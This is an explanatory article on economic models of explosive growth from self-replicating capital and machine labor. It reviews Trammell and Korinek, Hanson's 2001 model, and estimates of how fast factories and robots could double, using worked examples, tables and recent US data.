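# Self-Replicating Capital in Economic Models of Explosive Growth

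## How labor limits growth and what self-replicating capital changes

Self-replicating capital is a stock of productive equipment that can make more of itself without human labor. Capital here means produced things that help to make other things, such as factories, machines, robots, computers and power plants. Mines, smelters, chip plants and assembly lines would qualify if together they could build another set of themselves without people, even if no single machine could copy itself. No economy has such a stock today. In standard growth theory, a country cannot grow indefinitely by accumulating machines because it runs short of people to work them. Economists study self-replicating capital because it removes that limit.

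Nearly all predictions of very fast growth depend on full automation, in which machines can do every physical and cognitive task that production needs. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used "explosive growth" to mean gross world product rising by more than 30% a year. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years. US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*, and a doubling at that rate takes about 35 years.

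### Why more machines are not enough

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of capital, labor and other inputs. Here Y is a year's output, K is the capital stock and L is the number of workers. People consume part of Y and save the rest, a share s, which in these models becomes new capital. A fraction d of the existing capital wears out, or depreciates, each year. The capital stock therefore changes by sY − dK a year, and it grows only while more capital is added than wears out.

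In a workshop with ten machinists, the first ten lathes give each machinist one to use. A few more save time spent walking and waiting. The fortieth sits idle most of the time because nobody is free to run it, yet it rusts as fast as the first.

A formula with the same property is Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). With one unit of labor, one unit of capital gives one unit of output, ten give 1.8, and no amount gives more than 2. Suppose people save 20% of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Capital grows toward 7 units, where output is 1.75, saving and depreciation are both 0.35, and growth stops. If people save 40% instead, capital approaches 15 units and output approaches 1.875, which is only 7% higher and leaves them less to consume.

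How tightly labor limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other (formally, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms choose when their relative price changes by 1%). In the formula above, it is one half. When the elasticity is below one, capital and labor are gross complements, and the scarcer input holds back output. When it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At the extreme, they are perfect substitutes, as in Y = 0.5K + 0.5L. The table holds labor at one unit and weights the inputs equally throughout.

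| Elasticity of substitution | Output, K = 1 | Output, K = 10 | Output, K = 100 | What one more machine adds as K grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | falls to zero; output never passes 2 |
| 1 ("Cobb-Douglas") | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | falls to zero, though output has no ceiling |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30.3 | falls to 0.25 and stays there |
| infinite | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | 0.5 always |

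The last column matters most for growth. If the yield of an extra machine falls toward zero, depreciation eventually offsets all new investment, however much people save. If the yield levels off above zero and people save enough of it to exceed depreciation, capital can keep accumulating on its own. An elasticity of substitution above one can be enough for this, even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers.

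Rich economies have kept growing for two centuries, even though most estimates put the elasticity at or below one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek attribute that growth to labor-augmenting technology, which makes each worker about 2% more productive every year. If each worker comes to do the work of B workers, the ceiling of 2 in the example becomes 2B, and it keeps rising with technology as capital accumulates.

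### What changes when machines can do the work

Trammell and Korinek's basic case is perfect substitution:

Y = AK + BL

B is the output of one worker. If output is counted in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Total output is the sum of what the machines and the workers produce. Each machine contributes A whether or not anyone runs it, so the fortieth lathe adds as much output as the first.

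Once machines produce far more than workers do, the capital stock grows at a rate of sA − d. If A = 0.5, a machine needs two years to build another. If people save 60% of output (s = 0.6), each machine leads to 0.3 new machines a year. After 5% depreciation (d = 0.05), capital grows at 0.25 a year. At a continuous growth rate g, capital doubles every 0.693/g years, which is 2.8 years here. This growth is slightly too slow to meet Davidson's threshold.

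Growth in this formula depends heavily on the saving rate. With the same machines and a saving rate of 20%, capital grows at 5% a year and takes 14 years to double. At 10% it does not grow at all, because new machines only replace old ones. It is unclear whether people would save as much as 60%. A higher A raises the return on capital and therefore the interest rate, which can either increase or reduce saving. Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live on wages save a smaller share than people who live on capital, so a shift of income toward owners of capital could raise saving. But they also cite models in which impatient retirees hold most of the capital and spend it.

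In standard theory, a household that plans ahead lets its consumption grow at (r − δ)/η, where r is the return after depreciation, δ is the household's impatience and η measures how much it dislikes uneven consumption. With r = 0.45, δ = 0.02 and η = 2, consumption grows at about 21.5% a year, and the economy has to save roughly 53% of output to sustain that. Households would therefore save about this much without being unusually thrifty if machines paid for themselves in two years.

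With A constant, capital grows at a steady rate, doubling every 2.8 years. Growth accelerates only if A rises. If A grew by 5% a year, it would reach 1 after 14 years. Capital would then grow at 0.55 a year, and a doubling would take 1.3 years. People might respond to such returns by saving less, but Trammell and Korinek show that for ordinary preferences (η constant, or at least bounded) the saving rate cannot fall quickly enough to cancel the acceleration. Whether A would rise, through automated research or otherwise, is a question about technology that replication alone does not settle.

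The model also implies that labor's share of income falls as capital accumulates. This share is BL/(AK + BL). With A and B both at 0.5 and one unit of labor, it is 50% when there is one unit of capital, 9% when there are ten, and 1% when there are a hundred. Wages themselves need not fall. Under perfect substitution a worker still earns B, and if machines are good but imperfect substitutes, wages rise because capital still complements labor a little.

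### Tasks that only people can do

The main objection is that full automation may never arrive, and that almost-full automation would affect growth very differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As an example, Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but no one's productivity has risen by that factor.

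Their model, in Trammell and Korinek's version, splits production into a continuum of tasks that are gross complements. Machines can do a fraction b of them, and people must do the rest. With an elasticity of one half between tasks, and enough capital that workers can leave the automated tasks altogether, output is

Y = 1/(b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

If L is the amount of labor and b is the share of tasks machines can do, output cannot exceed L/(1 − b)², however much capital there is. For one unit of labor, the ceiling is 4 when machines can do half the tasks, 100 when they can do 90%, and 10,000 when they can do 99%. The ceilings are lower if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. As the elasticity of substitution approaches zero, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated falls from 100 toward 10.

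The objection is right that capital alone cannot keep the economy growing at any b below one. But a hundredfold rise in output would be an enormous change, and the economy could grow rapidly for a long time before the last human tasks stopped that growth. The model also fits the past fairly well. If the set of human tasks shrinks by 1% a year and capital is plentiful, output grows by 2% a year, because workers move into the remaining tasks and more of each gets done. We should therefore expect two centuries of automation with steady growth while b is below one, and that history is little evidence about an economy in which b reaches one.

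How much the weak links slow growth in practice depends heavily on when the remaining tasks are automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk and paper by Jones, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, largely because of earlier automation. The two disagree about timing and bottlenecks, but both accept that growth could speed up a lot.

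Trammell and Korinek argue that the invention of new tasks need not keep b below one, because humans have a finite set of physical and cognitive capabilities, and machines with all of them could do any new task a human could. This seems right, but it does not cover work that customers want done specifically by a human, such as childcare, sport or religious services.

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In the model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, in some cases because automating it is not worth the computing power. Restrepo's examples of where that computing power would go instead include reducing existential risks (Fortune, 2026). In the long run, output becomes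 linear in computing power and labor, as in Y = AK + BL, and labor's share of income goes to zero.

So the survival of human jobs refutes the prediction of capital-driven growth only if those jobs hold growth back. But Restrepo assumes that machines can do all economically valuable work. *Discussion*, a published comment by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), describes the setting as one with both artificial general intelligence and abundant computing resources. Someone who thinks an essential task will resist automation rejects Restrepo's assumption, so the distinction between two kinds of work gives them no reason to change their mind.

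A case from Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray weakens the condition. In Trammell and Korinek's account of it, machines replace workers only in making capital goods, while consumer goods still need people. Let s now stand for the share of capital used to make more capital. The capital stock again grows at sA − d, because making capital requires no workers. Consumption is ((1 − s)K)^α L^(1 − α), a Cobb-Douglas formula with elasticity one. It grows α times as fast as capital, and labor's share in making consumer goods stays at 1 − α. If capital grows at 0.25 a year and α is 0.4, consumption grows at 0.1 a year and doubles about every seven years, and wages grow at the same rate.

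The result requires that elasticity to be exactly one. If capital and labor are gross complements in consumer goods, consumption hits the old ceiling while the machines go on multiplying. If they are gross substitutes, the labor share falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek call unit elasticity an edge case and set it aside. Whatever that elasticity, a closed loop of machines making machines would be enough for the capital stock to explode, even if people still did the cooking and nursing. How much people benefited would depend on how consumer goods were produced.

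### Whether machines already substitute for labor

In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek concluded from aggregate data that capital and labor were still gross complements, that the growth rate was not rising, and that any increase in capital's share of income was modest and easy to explain by other forces. They relied on a 2021 paper by William Nordhaus and on work in progress by one of them that extends his analysis to 2025. The same work examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where a loop of the Mookherjee–Ray kind would have to begin, and found little sign of one.

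US growth looks faster in 2026, but quarterly rates vary widely. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% one quarter later and 0.2% at the end of that year. According to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the average since 1947 is 3.1%, and heavy AI investment raised output less than it might have because much of the equipment was imported.

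Output per hour is a better guide, since it should climb steeply once machines take over work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter and 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. These figures could still include a small effect from AI. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, too little to distinguish from quarterly swings.

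The labor share has fallen, as the models predict, but most of the fall came long before current AI. Labor received 66.2% of US nonfarm business output in late 1960 and has mostly received between 54% and 57% since 2010. Its share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). In the Y = AK + BL model, output per hour also grows rapidly as the labor share collapses, and that rapid growth has not appeared.

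The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly tracker that Trammell also works on, follows twelve US indicators and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Seven indicators, including output, productivity and energy use, are neutral, and three give mild evidence. The tracker rates the evidence as strong for the other two, which are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. Both are old trends, however, and an old trend can be rated strong just by continuing, because the tracker compares recent values with a range centered on each series' 2010 level.

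The most telling indicator of self-replication is the share of spending that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If machines were made entirely by other machines, this share would be 100%. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling.

A sudden change is still possible. Trammell and Korinek point out that if automation starts with research, economic statistics would give little warning. Today's elasticity also applies only to today's machines. If machines that can do all the work become possible, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Trammell and Korinek trace this argument in part to a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson.

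## Hanson's 2001 model of growth with machine labor

Hanson asked what happens to growth and wages once machine workers become cheaper than human ones. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), a mailing-list post about the first version of the paper, already gave the two main answers, that growth could rise tenfold or more and that wages could fall as fast as computer prices. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the 2001 version, starts with a deliberately simple model and then adds complications.

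### When investors start building machine workers

In the simplest model, output is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

A is now the general level of technology, not the number of machines that one machine can build. L is labor. M is ordinary computers, which help people work but cannot replace them. K is everything else that people invest in, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how much each input affects output. For example, 1% more labor raises output by α%. Hanson separates computers from other capital only because computer prices had been falling so much faster.

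Labor is the sum of human workers and machine workers, L = H + U. A machine worker is a computer that can do any job a person can, and its price P falls along with the price of ordinary computers. In this model, people can build machine workers from the start, but the machines are too expensive at first.

An investor who buys a machine today will compete with people who buy cheaper ones next year. The machine must therefore earn the interest on its price plus the loss in its value. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, investors want 5% interest, and machine prices fall at 35% a year. The machine has to earn about $40,000 in its first year. If a person does the same work for $30,000, no one will build it. But wages rise as the economy grows, and machine prices keep falling, so machine workers eventually become worth building. From then on, investors build them until the wage for either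 kind of worker just covers what a machine has to earn.

Hanson's formula for steady growth is

g = (gA + α·gH − γ·gP)/(1 − β − γ)

Here g is the growth rate of output, and gA, gH and gP are the growth rates of technology, the human population and computer prices. Falling computer prices make gP negative and add to growth. The numerator combines the outside sources of growth. Dividing by the denominator amplifies their effect, because people invest part of any extra output in capital, which produces more output.

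Automation changes this formula only by moving labor's share α into γ, because investors can now buy labor at price P, as they buy computers. As a result, human population growth drops out of the formula, falling machine prices apply to a much larger part of the economy, and the denominator shrinks.

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. The population grows at 1.5% a year and technology at 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. The two growth rates are then:

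- before automation, (0.010 + 0.00375 + 0.0069)/0.48 = 0.043
- after automation, (0.010 + 0.0936)/0.23 = 0.45

Growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Hanson calls these parameter values conservative. If all three shares are 20% larger, and technology growth is reduced to keep growth before automation the same, output doubles in under six months.

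### How much of the jump comes from replication

The 45% depends on falling machine prices, not just on machines multiplying without limit. In this example, machines become 30 times cheaper every decade. The top row of the table below is Hanson's. The other rows are new calculations that put slower price declines into the same formula and change nothing else.

| Machine prices | Growth before automation | Growth after automation | Doubling time after |
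|---|---|---|---|
| halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| halve every 5 years | 3.4% | 21% | 3.4 years |
| halve every 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | 5.6 years |
| constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

If machine prices stay constant, full automation raises the growth rate by only half, to a level Hanson treats as familiar. Falling machine prices account for about nine tenths of the model's 45% growth rate.

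Replication adds so little to growth here because the three exponents add up to 0.77. Doubling workers, computers and all other capital together raises output by only 71%. Ten such doublings multiply output by about 200, when constant returns would give 1,024. Copying therefore cannot sustain growth by itself, and if technology and machine prices both stood still, growth in the fully automated economy would fade to zero. For the same reason, the saving rate does not appear in the formula. In the Y = AK + BL economy, saving 60% of output instead of 20% turned slow growth into fast growth. Here it would make the economy larger but would not change its long-run growth rate.

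Hanson assumed diminishing returns partly to keep growth steady rather than accelerating, and did not say what the missing 0.23 stands for. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as a fixed factor, an input such as land whose quantity production cannot increase. If a is the share of inputs that people can accumulate, and technology improves all production at rate gA, then

g = gA/(1 − a)

When machines cannot do human work, the share of inputs that can accumulate, a, is about 33%, and the multiplier on technology growth is 1.5. With full automation, everything except land can accumulate. Trammell and Korinek give land a share of 5%, so a rises to 95% and the multiplier to 20. If technology improves by 1% a year, full automation therefore raises economic growth from 1.5% to 20% a year, even if machines do not get cheaper relative to other goods.

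So how much replication matters depends mostly on the fixed factor's share of income. Hanson's numbers imply a share of 23%. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not clearly rising. The lower figure seems a better guide to an economy near its present size. Hanson also concedes that growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns. But the 5% figure reflects today's prices. If people cannot easily substitute other inputs for land, its share will rise as machines multiply, and in the limit land will cap output. Trammell and Korinek think this cap is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

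Hanson's later popular article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives three reasons for faster growth: people can make machine workers much faster than they can raise and educate children, computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and innovation speeds up when more people use and study computers. Hanson writes that the ability to make workers as needed "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". In the constant-price case of the 2001 model, the growth rate less than doubles, so that claim holds only if the fixed factor is smaller than the paper assumed.

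The assumption about prices also covers more than computer chips. A machine that replaces a plumber needs a body, and bodies may not get cheaper as fast as chips. Hanson's most detailed version of the model separates hardware from software and lets only hardware prices fall quickly. Growth still speeds up, but the effect can be smaller. If half of labor's share goes to hardware that halves in price every two years, and the other half to software and robot bodies at constant prices, the simple formula gives growth of 26% a year instead of 45%, which puts it below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

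### Human-only jobs, gradual automation and learning

Some customers may insist on being served by a person. If such jobs keep a share of 0.05, one fifth of labor's previous share, Hanson finds that output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, which is still growth of about 31% a year. The slowdown is mild because the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between human work and everything else. If human work were instead a gross complement to the rest of the economy, output would again have a ceiling.

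The simplest model also assumes that machines become competitive at every job at once. Hanson replaces this assumption with a range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. At any time, machines do all the jobs below some point in this ordering and people do the rest. That point moves up as machines get cheaper and human wages rise.

In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years. He assumes that people's advantage over machines is three times as large at the 75% point as at the 25% point, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. For machines to take over that many jobs, output per person must rise ninefold relative to the price of machines. One factor of three comes from people's greater advantage in the later jobs. The other comes from people's share of output,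 which falls to a third of its former level as the set of human jobs shrinks. Over four years, machine prices fall to a quarter and output per person grows 2.4 times, so the ratio rises by a factor of 9.6.

The 22% is a strong assumption, since it already includes much of the growth that automation is supposed to cause. But the example does not depend on it much. If output per person grew at only 2.8% a year, its rate before automation, the same shift would take about six years. Falling computer prices are again the main reason the shift is so fast. At constant machine prices and 2.8% growth, it would take almost 80 years.

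Hanson's third variation lets technology respond to production, through learning by doing. General technology improves with the total output that the economy has ever produced, raised to a power φ, and the price of computers falls with the total number ever made, raised to a power ψ. Steady growth becomes

g = α·gH/(1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

To match past growth, Hanson sets φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, so that each doubling of cumulative computer production cuts computer prices by 46%. Reducing labor's share from 0.25 to 0.241, with the difference going to machines, shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If technology growth is instead set outside the model, the same change shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. At a labor share of 0.24, the denominator is no longer positive, so steady growth is impossible and the growth rate rises without end.

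These results depend on a denominator that starts near zero, at 0.088, and falls by 0.091 for each percentage point of output that moves from human labor to machines. It starts so low because Hanson chose φ and ψ so that experience alone explains all past progress in technology and computer prices. If half of that progress had other causes, a one-point shift would have a much smaller effect. The variation shows that feedback from output to technology can matter far more than replication, but it is poor evidence that automating 1% of the economy would cause explosive growth. Hanson used fixed technology growth for the main results to avoid suspicion that they came from peculiar features of the model.

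### Why wages fall while owners grow rich

Before machine workers pay for themselves, wages rise in proportion to output per person. Afterwards, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. That cost falls with computer prices, so in Hanson's example wages halve every two years, even though output doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows faster than output, at about 80% a year, because investors spend a constant share of growing output on machines that keep getting cheaper. Output per worker, counting machines as workers, therefore falls quickly. Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian, after the economist who argued that population growth pushes incomes down to subsistence. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live if machines cost less than that to run.

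Income from capital rises while wages fall. Someone who earns $50,000 from work and $5,000 from investments when the transition begins would earn only $6,250 from the same work six years later. If this person has reinvested enough to keep the same fraction of the world's capital, the investments would bring in about $74,000 a year. Someone with the same job but no investments would have only the $6,250. Total human income can therefore rise very quickly while wages collapse, but the model does not determine how many people share in it.

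These results hold whether people own the machine workers outright or the machines are free and work off the debt that paid for their construction, because in both cases the machines' wages repay the investors. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expects the owners of real estate and of machine businesses to see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and argues that a small part of this wealth would let people live comfortably. Most people today live on wages, so whether they would get that small part depends on inheritance, taxes and politics.

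The fall in wages is less certain than the rise in growth. If customers reserve some jobs for people, and those jobs keep a fixed share of output, wages rise with output per person, which is almost 30% a year in the version with 27-month doublings. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's review shows that wages also depend on the kind of technical progress. Wages fall in Hanson's model because progress makes machine workers and other equipment cheaper at the same rate. If progress improves only the other equipment, investors still build machine workers eventually, but wages level off instead of falling.

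Imperfect substitution also helps workers. Trammell and Korinek find that, in an economy with a fixed factor and all progress going into capital, wages rise if the substitution parameter between capital and labor (one minus the inverse of the elasticity) is smaller than a. When land's share is 5%, wages rise at any elasticity below 20, so machines would have to be extremely close substitutes for people before wages fell.

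### The assumptions and the 2025 projection

Hanson assumes that people can build any kind of capital instantly, and that it starts producing at once and never wears out. These assumptions speed up growth, but mostly during the transition. With depreciation, the economy would have less capital at every date, but the formula would still give a growth rate of 45%, because that rate depends on technology and machine prices. Construction lags slow growth more in models where replication itself drives it. The assumption in Hanson's example that most favors fast growth is that machine prices keep halving every two years for every kind of work, however large the machine economy becomes.

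Other assumptions slow growth in the model. Except in the learning-by-doing variation, technology improves no faster in an economy that doubles every 18 months than in one that doubles every 16 years. The model also assumes strong diminishing returns. Hanson thinks the paper probably underestimates the effects of machine intelligence.

Hanson cites a separate projection from economic history to make a doubling time of 18 months seem less absurd. Its median prediction was that around 2025 the world economy would shift to doubling every one to two years, which would require annual growth of 41% to 100%. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, output doubles in 20 to 23 years.

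The projection came from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes two million years of history as a few long periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), each much faster than the one before. Hanson estimated when the next shift would come by assuming the industrial period would see about as many doublings of output as an earlier one. In a revision from May 2000, one way of fitting the data puts the next shift in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier period of economic growth is the guide. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short summary of the first version, allowed about 50 years for the shift and put the new doubling time anywhere between one month and four years.

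Hanson also tested the method on data ending in 1900. One version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industrial growth about 40 years later than the complete data did. Hanson concluded that the method was less reliable about timing than about growth rates. The miss in 2025 fits that conclusion and is a reason to give little weight to dates extrapolated from so few transitions. The miss does not test the growth formula, because the formula's 45% growth applies only once machine workers cost less than people across the whole economy.

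## How fast factories and robots could double with existing technology

In the Y = AK + BL economy, growth depends on A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The rough estimates below use data on today's factories and assume full automation but mostly current production methods. They suggest that capital could double every one to two years if the machine economy reinvested all its output, and every two or three years if people consumed much of it.

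### Two rough estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, starts with US manufacturing, which used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. If all that value took the form of new factories and equipment, the capital would double in about two years (5.4/2.6). Davidson and Hadshar adjust this estimate upward because complex factories often take more than a year to build and robots would have to replace workers, and downward because factories could run day and night. They guess that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

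They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would repay its cost. A US manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price includes only a small charge for the robot factory, whose owners might expect to recover its cost over ten years. If robots are to double every year, new factories have to recover their cost in one year, so the charge rises tenfold. In the extreme case where the whole $100,000 is factory cost, the doubling time is about two years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years at this step, then halve it because AI would replace the human cognitive work that goes into making robots. They trust this estimate less than the one from manufacturing data.

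The note is rough, by its own account. It prints "billions" where it means "trillions" and inverts the formulas for both doubling times, although the results are not inverted. It also puts the initial doubling time at about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The difference matters because doubling every three years means growth of 26% a year, just short of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

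A more basic problem is that factories need power plants, mines and roads, which would have to multiply along with them. Power plants need a lot of capital relative to their output, so a ratio for manufacturing alone can overstate how fast factories could double.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes those suppliers in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. Binder uses official tables of what each of 398 US sectors bought from the others in 2017, and data on the buildings and equipment each sector needs and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such input-output tables in the 1930s. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy with given production methods can expand if it reinvests everything. The mathematician John von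 Neumann worked out how to find it.

Suppose one machine in a workshop can make one new machine a year, using electricity that takes two machines at a power station to produce, and that nothing wears out. It then takes three machines to make one new one a year, so the economy can grow at a rate of only 0.33 a year. It reaches that rate when a third of its machines are in the workshop. With fewer there, it makes fewer new machines, and with more, some stand idle for lack of power. If electricity required no machines, the growth rate could be 1 a year.

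With many sectors, the condition is

x = Mx + Wx + gCx

Here x lists the output of every sector. Mx is what the sectors use up in production, Wx replaces worn-out capital, and Cx is the capital they need, so gCx is the new capital required to grow at rate g. Solving this equation, an eigenvalue problem, gives the mix of sectors that can all grow at the same rate with nothing left over. No other mix can sustain faster growth. For the US, that mix is heavy on industry, with machinery rising from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%.

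Binder replaces workers with two more sectors, robots and computing. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time workers, and a $425,000 server provides the computing for 130. The server figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. The table shows how the growth rate changes as Binder adds each cost. "Emergency" means running plants day and night, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance. "Nonstop" allows no pauses, so it gives an upper limit.

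| Costs included so far | Current hours | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| + robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| + costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| + construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| + consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If nothing is consumed, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in nine months at nonstop use. Consumption lengthens these times to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between emergency and nonstop use. The last row matches the earlier saving formula, (r − δ)/η, with η at 1.5 and impatience (δ) at 10% a year. That is very impatient, though Binder notes that people might discount the future heavily if they feared a catastrophe. With impatience at 2%, the growth rate at emergency use would be 0.38 a year instead of 0.32.

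In the original calculation, a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs cuts the growth rate at emergency use by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter article for general readers, describes this effect as insignificant. Growth does remain very fast, but the article understates how much these costs matter.

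Binder also ran a coarser version, with free labor and current working hours, for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data give implausibly high rates, the results range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The US figure is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. So the result is not peculiar to American industry. Every country's figure assumes full automation, so this check cannot test that assumption.

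### What construction lags cost

Hanson assumed that people can build capital instantly. To see what a lag does, suppose existing capital can produce new capital at a rate a, but each addition takes τ years to start working. The capital that starts work today was then the output of the smaller economy of τ years ago, so

g = a·e^(−gτ)

The growth rates below are this text's own calculation from that formula, not Binder's results.

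| Rate without a lag (a) | 6-month lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.03 |

Making capital ten times as productive raises growth only fourfold with a six-month lag, and less than threefold with a two-year lag. Lags therefore moderately slow an economy that doubles every year or so, but they become the main limit on one that could otherwise double every month.

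Binder's calculation assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The lag is only about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually, so a six-month lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. That is reasonable for factories, since most take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the lags were two years for structures and six months for equipment, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before counting depletion or consumption.

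### Ore, oil and electricity

As miners exhaust the best deposits, they have to dig up more rock for each ton of metal. The most important case is copper, whose average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that copper mining would need twice as much capital per ton in an economy five times as large. But mining is a small part of the economy, iron is abundant, and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

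This estimate is less reassuring once the economy has grown tenfold, which would take four years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. Copper grades would then be approaching the point where the remaining metal is in ordinary rock and takes at least a hundred times as much energy to extract.

Energy is a bigger problem. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil, leaving roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and multiplying it by five would take more than is left. Natural gas would last longer. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

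So a fast-growing economy would probably have to run on electricity from other sources, which need more capital. At costs projected for 2030 and emergency use, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not keep a solar grid running through the night, so the solar figure is optimistic.

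The main estimate allows for much less than this, lowering growth only from 0.79 to 0.70 to account for costlier mining and energy. If the economy ran on solar power and batteries, and people consumed as in the table above, growth would be about 0.23 a year even without construction lags, so the economy would double every three years, slightly too slow to count as explosive. The 2026 article does say that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, which seems a better central figure for full reinvestment than 1.2 years.

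### Why the first doubling is slow

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of sectors. The present US economy has too many shops, offices and homes and too few machine-tool plants. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present mix to the right one without letting consumption fall below its current level.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and take priority. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already large and need a lot of capital. With half of output saved and a half-year construction lag, energy output takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. With 30% saved and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Tearing down surplus buildings for reuse saves a few months at most, because people still use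 most buildings and houses are little help in building factories.

This is the best route for a planner who knows the future and has capable robots from the start. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same scarce machine tools, so four years is closer to a minimum than a forecast. But some of the shift toward robots and heavy industry might happen before automation is complete.

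Human workers could also become more productive during that time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing them: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The threefold gain looks too high. It is based on the gap between top and average firms, but Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity differences between plants to things AI could readily improve, such as management.

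### Cheaper equipment and older methods

Keeping 2017 production methods also makes the estimates too low in one respect, because firms chose those methods when labor was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder examines what firms would choose if labor were cheap and capital were expensive.

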